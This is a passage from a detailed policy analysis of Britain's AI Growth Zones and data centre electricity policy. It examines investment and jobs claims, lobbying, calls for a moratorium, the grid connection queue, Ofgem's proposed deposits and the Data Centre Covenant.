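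The southern zone runs from Newport to Bridgend and is further along. Powell (2026) notes with dismay in *The Data Centre Land Grab* that a campus of ten data centres has permission on the site of Bridgend's former Ford engine plant. The American company Vantage is developing in Bridgend. Dods reports that South Wales has secured its first announced commercial commitment to take capacity, which is better evidence of progress than another investment forecast.

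### Lanarkshire

Lanarkshire became the fifth zone on 29 January 2026. The Scottish company DataVita is building it with CoreWeave, an American firm that rents out AI chips. They plan up to 500 MW, £8.2 billion of private investment and more than 3,400 jobs. They also plan about £540 million for the local community over 15 years. That is about £36 million a year, several times what an English council could expect from business rates on one site.

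Building is under way in Lanarkshire. The UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, published in August 2026, gives the terms of loans that will pay to expand DataVita's existing data centre and build a second. Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, said that work was well advanced, that "every megawatt is contracted" and that the first facility would be finished in 2026. He was presumably referring only to these two buildings, because £300 million is less than 4% of the £8.2 billion.

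The National Wealth Fund, a public investment body, guaranteed 80% (£202 million) of the loans that three commercial banks made to DataVita. If DataVita could not repay them, taxpayers would cover most of the banks' losses. Investors in a private data centre would normally carry that risk.

The site's power supply is in dispute. In January ministers told Parliament that the campus would use "on-site renewable energy" for up to 500 MW. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation in July found that the development had misrepresented its plans for power on that scale. In August the government said instead that renewables would meet the site's needs "overwhelmingly" because of Scotland's low-carbon energy mix, a reason that would apply to any large electricity user in Scotland.

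### £28 billion and 15,000 jobs

In January 2026 ministers expected the five zones to bring at least £28 billion of private investment and up to 15,000 jobs. In May, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that over £28 billion "has been committed", though DataVita's loans did not come until three months later. Ministers did not say on either occasion what the total included.

Dods gives a more exact total of £28.2 billion. Subtracting Lanarkshire's £8.2 billion leaves £20 billion for the other four zones. Half of that is probably Blackstone's money for Blyth, which the firm had committed before the zone existed. The £20 billion could instead be the North East's estimate alone, which is the same figure, but then the total would omit Blackstone's money, the firmest commitment in the region. On the first, more likely reading, more than a third of the investment credited to the programme was coming to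 Britain anyway.

The jobs figure is even weaker. The government promised over 4,000 jobs in Northumberland in September 2024 and raised this to 5,000 when it announced the zone. DSIT admitted to the campaign group Foxglove that the estimates came from the developer and that it had reused the figure for South Wales. It told Action to Protect Rural Scotland that it had scaled the same number down to get 3,400 for Lanarkshire. If DSIT used the full 5,000 for South Wales, about 13,400 of the 15,000 jobs come from one developer's estimate for one site.

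Few of the 5,000 jobs would be permanent ones in the data centres. A minister said that the North East project would create 1,600 jobs directly, 1,200 of them in construction. The other 400 people would run ten data centres, and Clark and colleagues also give 400 as the number for the Blyth campus. That is one permanent job on site for every £25 million invested. The rest of the 5,000 would have to come from suppliers and local spending. When asked for a breakdown, the government said it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where they would be.

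Job estimates for data centres across Britain are also disputed. Verdant, a think tank, estimated in September 2026 that the country's planned data centres would create about a quarter of the permanent jobs that the industry projects. *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026) reports that techUK and the government both rejected Verdant's method. Neither Verdant's national estimate nor the industry's supports the job totals for the zones, which the government calculated by reusing one developer's figure.

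### What designation has added

The North East had its planning permission and its main investor before it became a zone. DataVita already had a data centre in Lanarkshire and has worked in Scotland for more than ten years. In the government's press release, Quinn attributed lenders' willingness to now back a Scottish project of this size to "the impact AI is having" rather than to the zone.

Designation has probably helped a little. The government had said the National Wealth Fund would look to support data centres in the zones, and the fund's chief executive says private finance is hard to secure for new infrastructure on this scale. The zones may also have got officials, network companies and developers to deal with problems together. But neither the discount nor the business rates can pay out before April 2027, and so far the government seems mostly to have designated projects that were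 already under way. Dods reaches a milder version of this view and finds too little evidence to show how much of the activity would not have happened without designation.

Designation also cannot provide developers with customers. *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports on a Science Works study of planned data centres across Britain, which found that only 13% of the planned capacity was under construction and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the study, said it suggested that demand for British compute "might be low too", in addition to the known problems with planning and power. Because these percentages are based on capacity, a few very large proposals can lower them. Developers may also have tenants they have not announced, and any fast-growing industry will have more projects planned than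 under construction.

The estate agent Savills sees a shortage instead. Only 8% of British data centre capacity was vacant in early 2026, compared with 27% in 2016, according to ITPro's *The UK is running on fumes*. But by Savills's count London has 1,637 of the country's 1,803 MW, so one 500 MW zone would hold three times as much as everything now running outside the capital. Low vacancy in London, where customers want to be near one another and near existing networks, is weak evidence that they will rent space in Anglesey. *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) reports that much of today's capacity is unused. This can be consistent with Savills's figure, since a tenant may rent space and then draw far less power than it has reserved.

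Peter Griffiths, executive chairman of the developer Argyll Data Development, says Britain's AI plans depend as much on electricity as on investment. He welcomed the grid help in October's Data Centre Covenant, a voluntary deal between the government and developers, but said its success would depend on how quickly it turned proposals into working infrastructure. The covenant also offers strategic projects outside the zones quicker grid connections, so being inside one is less of an advantage.

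### Who ministers met

Spotlight on Corruption examined meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, and sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups. Ministers met 137 companies but only two community groups, both after the government had decided to designate their areas as AI Growth Zones. One group, from Chapelhall in Lanarkshire, met Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, on the day she announced the zone there. No environmental group met a minister or an official in the two most senior grades.

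Some imbalance is natural in a programme designed to attract private developers, and the count leaves out meetings with more junior officials. The timing is harder to excuse, because all 30 outside organisations that ministers met about AI infrastructure in the three months before the November 2025 policy paper were businesses. Five of the ten councils and devolved governments with a zone on their territory had no contact with DSIT's ministers or most senior officials before designation, apart from the formal applications.

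A government spokesperson replied that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them", and the government says it welcomes the views of environmental groups. It has also said repeatedly that it consulted such groups, but *The Government Claims It Consulted Green Groups on Data Centres* (Smoke, 2026) found no evidence that it had. Germany, Canada and Ireland all held public consultations on their national data centre strategies, which Spotlight on Corruption says led to tougher environmental requirements. Britain has consulted on its planning rules but has held no national consultation on the zones.

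### Calls for a moratorium

The SNP, which governs Scotland, voted in July 2026 to freeze all new data centres, a step that could stall the Lanarkshire zone (Stan, 2026, *Scotland weighs datacentre freeze that could stall UK AI*). Six weeks later Stephen Flynn, the Scottish government's economy secretary, welcomed the Lanarkshire loans and the jobs they would bring. Developers like Scotland for its wind, cool weather and open land, and they have planned or announced at least 6 GW there (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*), three times Britain's current capacity.

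In late August, when most of the country was in drought, Green Party leader Zack Polanski told the BBC that the government should pause data centre construction because nobody had properly assessed the environmental effects. He accused Labour of putting technology billionaires ahead of places short of water (Novara Media, *Zack Polanski Calls for Temporary Ban on ‘Energy Guzzling’ Data Centres*, 2026). The government answered that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan to use clean power and use water responsibly. Rosa Curling of Foxglove said that Big Tech would get exactly such a cheque without urgent action (Hegarty, *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call to “put the brakes*, 2026).

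Ian Lavery, the Labour MP whose Blyth and Ashington constituency includes the North East zone's largest site, questioned the prime minister on 9 September. He asked for a moratorium until regulation caught up and for a levy on critical national infrastructure. Burnham replied, "At this point, I won't go as far as a moratorium." He said communities had to see the benefits and that data centres could be a "magnet" for other investment.

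The magnet argument has some support in Lanarkshire, where Dell is moving its Scottish team to a business park linked to the zone, though relocating a team does not in itself create jobs. Results from earlier enterprise zones, which also offered businesses special terms in chosen places, are discouraging. In a review cited by Dods, the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth found mixed evidence that residents gained work and limited evidence that nearby areas benefited.

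Cottle-Hunkin's petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, which more than 32,000 people have signed, asks for a halt to data centres and large batteries only outside the zones. The government refused on 17 September. Had it agreed, designation would have become very valuable, because developers could have built only inside the zones. In October, Spotlight on Corruption called for a pause that would also cover new zones, and in November protesters gathered in Edinburgh. That month the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" and said building would continue (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

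## Electricity: the AI Energy Council, the grid queue and the Data Centre Covenant

Ministers can give a growth zone priority for electricity, but they can't allocate capacity that the grid doesn't have. They announced the AI Energy Council in their January 2025 response to Clifford's plan so that energy and technology companies could advise them on the problem.

### What the AI Energy Council can do

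The UK government's press release for the Council's first meeting, *AI Energy Council to ensure UK’s energy infrastructure ready for AI revolution*, lists 14 member organisations. They include the energy regulator Ofgem, the National Energy System Operator (NESO, the public corporation that runs Britain's electricity system), National Grid, EDF, ScottishPower, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the infrastructure investor Brookfield. The Centre for Net Zero, part of the Octopus Energy group, joined later. No consumer group or environmental campaign belongs to the Council, although Ofgem has a duty to protect consumers.

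The Council has no powers of its own. Under the AI Energy Council's terms of reference (2025), members advise ministers on whether the energy system is ready for AI, on low-carbon power and on using AI safely within the energy system. They are unpaid and may discuss only information fit for public release. The Council is therefore poorly placed to tell serious projects from speculative ones, because a developer's customers and finances are usually confidential.

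| Meeting | Chairs | Main subjects | Work agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2025 | Peter Kyle and Ed Miliband, the technology and energy secretaries | Terms of reference; a forecast from the research group Epoch AI that AI could need tens of gigawatts by 2030 | Widen the Council's questions to include sites and business models |
| 30 June 2025 | Kyle and Miliband | Demand forecasts; where the grid has room | A working group on demand from inference; a look at grid access in uncongested regions |
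| 1 December 2025 | Kanishka Narayan and Lord Vallance, junior ministers | Help for growth zones; speculative applications; developers building their own connections | Assess demand of 6, 8 and 10 GW; report supply bottlenecks; advise on self-build |
| 13 April 2026 | Narayan and Michael Shanks, junior ministers | Data centres that can cut their electricity use | A sub-group on flexibility under the energy department; on-site power at a later meeting |

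Clifford attended the AI Energy Council's first two meetings as the prime minister's adviser, and its minutes for April 2025 list him among the officials. It is hard to trace any decision to the Council. Its minutes for December 2025 describe officials presenting a growth-zone package that the government had published 18 days earlier.

The policy that the AI Energy Council most plausibly influenced is the electricity discount for zones in Scotland and northern England. According to the council's minutes for June 2025, NESO showed members a map with spare grid capacity in the north of Scotland and heavy congestion in the South East. Members also discussed high prices and agreed to explore what regions such as Scotland could offer through the zones. The government announced the discount that November. The discussion may have helped, but NESO and the companies could have made the same case to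 ministers without a council.

The government appears not to have published minutes of any meeting since April 2026. The terms of reference gave the Council a 12-month term, which the chairs could renew. If that term began with the first meeting, it ended five days before the fourth meeting. Burnham then disbanded DSIT, which had supplied one of the two chairs and part of the secretariat.

### Six gigawatts needed, 73 requested

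The government estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030 to protect its national interest. In evidence to the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, NESO forecast less than that for data centres of every kind, at 5.2 GW by the same year within a range of 3.7 to 6.3 GW. NESO told the Council in April that 6 GW was manageable but going further would require more work.

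NESO expected its 5.2 GW of capacity to use just over 20 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2030, about 44% of what those sites would use at full capacity all year. It has since forecast only 14.6 TWh for 2031, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). But network companies have to build for the most power a site may draw, so low average use does not remove the need for new lines.

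Developers have asked for far more than either figure. The connections queue for large electricity users grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to Ofgem's consultation *Curate* (29 July 2026). Peak demand in Great Britain is about 45 GW. Some 315 data centre projects account for about 73 GW of the queue, and 40 of them have requested at least 500 MW each. NESO puts the average British data centre in 2025 at 12 MW.

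Ofgem calculates that building all 73 GW would cost £693 billion. For comparison, it cites a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. The government's 6 GW target is about a twelfth of the data centre queue, so the government could still meet it if most of these projects were never built.

Many probably will. A place in the queue costs little, while a grid connection and planning permission make land much more valuable. Some firms specialise in securing both and then selling the site, and they can hold places for several sites and profit by selling one or two. Serious developers also apply in more than one place in case they fail to get planning permission or power. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers changed at least 9 GW of planned battery projects in the queue into data centres.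 Many of the developers are looking for tenants among the same few companies.

Even data centres that open take seven years on average to reach full demand, according to industry feedback to NESO, and some large ones may never reach it.

Speculative projects still do harm because network companies must plan for them, which can lead to the wrong lines being built, and because serious projects wait behind them. techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* puts the longest waits at eight years. Removing speculative projects would shorten the queue but not end the shortage. Energy officials told the Council that a substantial amount of genuine demand would remain.

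### Ofgem's price for a place in the queue

Ofgem wants to make it expensive for developers to hold a place in the grid queue and easier for them to lose it. Under its July proposals, a developer planning a data centre of 40 MW or more would put up between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW when it accepted a connection offer. For a 100 MW site, that is £24 million to £71 million. The developer would get the money back when the site connected and forfeit it if the project collapsed.

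Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer and enough money, and that they had ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times. Those that failed could lose their place in the queue. Both rules would cover projects already in the queue, with some exemptions and grace periods.

The proposed charge is much higher than the foreign examples Ofgem cites: €40,000 per MW in Spain, $50,000 in Texas and about $70,000 at a utility in Georgia. To see whether the charge would drive away serious developers, Ofgem modelled a 100 MW data centre with a return of 14.7% a year. The return fell to 14.5% with the lowest charge and a connection in 2029, and to 13% with the highest charge and a connection in 2035.

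The burden therefore grows with the wait, which a developer often cannot control. Ofgem replies that serious developers may gain more from a shorter queue than they lose by tying up the money, but that depends on how many others leave the queue.

Most respondents to Ofgem's earlier call for views supported some kind of charge. Only 18 supported the single deposit that Ofgem chose, compared with 31 for returning the money in stages and 36 for a charge that rises over time. Ofgem preferred the deposit because it is simple and deters speculators at the start. It concedes that a developer who has already paid has less reason to keep reviewing whether the project makes sense.

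A deposit also favours companies that can afford to hold a site they may never use. Requiring developers to have a customer is a better test of demand, and a demanding one when more than two-fifths of planned capacity has no announced tenant. Ofgem said it would decide later in 2026.

### Could data centres use less at the right moment?

Britain needs much of its grid for only a few hours a year, when demand is highest. A data centre that could cut its electricity use in those hours might connect sooner. Officials were exploring three ways to arrange this, according to the AI Energy Council's minutes for April 2026.

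One option is curtailment, in which data centres cut their electricity use when the grid is under severe strain. Another is a non-firm connection. The developer gets power earlier but accepts interruptions under conditions agreed in advance, usually until the network company finishes strengthening the grid. The third is to pay data centres that volunteer to use less.

The Royal Academy of Engineering told the meeting that flexibility had large potential. It cited modelling by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in which 1% flexibility could accommodate all the data centres the agency expects worldwide by 2035. The figure is global, though, and flexibility elsewhere does little to help a site whose local substation is full.

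Operators were open to volunteering but disliked non-firm connections. They have promised cloud customers round-the-clock service, and they cannot easily tell which customers run critical national infrastructure. They warned that non-firm connections could deter investors and leave sites dependent on diesel generators, which cause pollution and permit problems. Several attendees said badly designed incentives would send the work abroad.

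Some of these obstacles are negotiable. Companies wrote the service contracts and could offer cheaper ones to customers who accept interruptions. Other developers have told NESO that they might accept a non-firm connection if it brought power sooner. In the winter of 2022–23, when gas and electricity were expensive, Google moved non-urgent work between places and times in Europe.

The type of work is a harder limit on data centres' ability to cut power use at peak times. An operator can pause a training run until the evening peak passes, but chatbot users will not wait that long for an answer. The IEA told the Council in 2025 that inference, not training, would account for most of AI's future energy use. The most promising idea from the April meeting was to slow chips slightly or draw on batteries for a while, instead of shutting machines down. Ministers sensibly asked members to separate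 genuine constraints from problems that policy could fix, but the operators who know most about the constraints also gain from exaggerating them.

### Prices, bills and gas

Data centres that do get connected face high prices. Anthony at GridteamAI points out that very large business users in Britain paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour in the second half of 2025, the most among the 14 countries in the government's price tables. The median was 10.47p, and users in France paid 6.23p. At those prices, a 100 MW data centre using three-quarters of its capacity would pay about £143 million a year in Britain and £41 million in France. Even with the largest growth-zone discount, 2.4p per kilowatt-hour in Scotland, it would pay nearly twice the median price.

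Price is surely part of the reason so little of the queue has been built, and Anthony considers it the best single explanation. But developers asked for 73 GW knowing what electricity costs in Britain, and some of those ready to build cannot get connected. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* promises 10,000 energy-intensive firms a 20–25% discount on electricity from April 2027, but only manufacturers qualify.

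The government argues that data centres could reduce everyone else's bills, because they would pay part of the fixed cost of the grid. A witness made the same case to MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, and added that data centre companies had agreed to buy about 60% of the output of Moray West, a large Scottish wind farm. The argument is strongest where the grid has spare capacity, because when network companies must build new lines for a data centre, households gain only if the operator pays enough of the cost.

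Location also affects emissions. Grid constraints forced British wind farms to waste 8.3 TWh in 2024, nearly twice the 4.5 TWh that data centres took from the grid that year. Even a data centre built beside those wind farms would need another source of electricity when the wind dropped. NESO thinks that at most 20% of future data centre demand could go to Scotland, and only if developers had strong incentives to build there. A source at NESO told Alexander that the 20% figure was not a forecast.

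Critics fear the UK will follow Ireland, where data centres used 23% of electricity in 2025. Paul Murphy, an opposition member of the Irish parliament, told Alexander that data centres had absorbed all the renewable capacity added since 2017 and that household bills had not fallen. Some operators that could not get grid connections near Dublin turned to sites that run on gas.

More than 100 British projects are considering gas while they wait for grid connections, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* (2026). The developer Questpit Limited proposes a gas power station for its data centre campus that is big enough to count by itself as nationally significant infrastructure. A government spokesperson told Alexander that data centres should use clean British power, with exceptions "only in extremely limited circumstances". Exceptions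 would no longer be so limited if even a fraction of the 100 projects went ahead with gas. The government aims for 95% clean power by 2030, but The Next Web cites a forecaster who expects about 83%.

### Loughton

Nscale wanted to turn an old scaffolding warehouse at Loughton in Essex into a data centre, which it called Britain's biggest AI supercomputer, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*. The project had nearly everything it needed except electricity, and because it is not in a growth zone, it had no claim to the priority for grid capacity that zones get. Loughton Town Council asked for proof that the project would not raise residents' costs.

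The £2 billion site had planning permission, and Microsoft had agreed to rent 23,000 Nvidia chips there. The site would start at 50 MW and might grow to 90 MW. Running continuously at 90 MW, it would use as much electricity as about 315,000 homes, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026).

In July 2026, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the 90 MW connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. Nscale talked to the Californian company Bloom Energy about fuel cells that can run on natural gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. By October the expected date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s.

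The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft, the only announced customer for Nscale's Loughton data centre, had pulled out. Reuters gave no reason, and Microsoft declined to comment (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center*, 2026). The lack of power probably mattered, since Microsoft and Nscale are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. But Microsoft may also have had financial reasons, as shares in rival data centre developers had fallen sharply the week before (Telegraph report quoted in Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays*, 2026). Nscale says it remains committed to the site (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026).

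Nscale's Loughton project illustrates a difficulty with Ofgem's proposals. A 90 MW project would have to put up between £21 million and £64 million, and Nscale's money could be tied up into the 2030s. Nscale had a customer when it learned of the delay, but under the new rules it might need to find another to keep its place in the queue, and few customers will sign up for a building without power.

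Growth-zone status might have moved Nscale ahead of other projects, but it would not have created capacity in the congested South East. In that respect, the Loughton case supports the government's decision to put most of its zones in Wales, Scotland and the North East.

### The Data Centre Covenant

HM Treasury published *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) alongside the Budget, ten days after the news about Microsoft. It sets five tests that the government encourages all data centres to meet and requires "strategic" ones to meet if they want extra help.

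Under the first test, data centres should cover the energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request. Under the second, developers of strategic sites should agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, with "substantial investment" linked to the size of the project. The third test covers the environment. New data centres should use no more than 0.3 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for each unit that reaches the computers, limit their use of public water and, where practical, supply waste heat to nearby buildings. Under the fourth, projects should provide lasting jobs and apprenticeships and contribute to British AI hardware. The fifth test concerns national security.

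In return, Alexander reports, a "ministerial control centre" is to "use the power of the state to accelerate time to power". The government would reserve grid connections for strategic projects, give them extra capacity and speed up planning. It would also let them generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection, which Nscale was already trying to arrange at Loughton.

The original offer depended on where a developer built. The Covenant extends priority to strategic projects anywhere, but developers must do more in return. The government promised public money to areas that host growth zones, but under the Covenant, developers of strategic sites must pay for local benefits themselves, on top of what planning rules already require.

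The requirements on flexibility are weaker. The Treasury wants data centres to support a flexible energy system and strategic ones to report each year on whether they take part in flexibility services. The environmental test does not require them to take part, which is close to the voluntary approach that operators preferred in April. The test also requires strategic sites to report their emissions but does not limit them, so a site could run on gas and still pass.

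The Treasury did not define "strategic", as Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out, so Nscale could not tell from the text whether Loughton would qualify. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* welcome the promise of faster connections but warn that unclear conditions could complicate investment decisions. Langford (2026), of the energy supplier SmartestEnergy, writes in *The Data Centre Covenant's missing piece* that the Covenant will be valuable only if suppliers, developers and operators plan together.

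Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told Alexander that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". She contrasted it with Denmark, which is moving data centres to the back of its grid queue. Jones and the lawyers want different things, but the Covenant's vague terms are a problem for both. Developers cannot budget for "substantial" local investment, or be held to it by residents, until the government decides how much that is.
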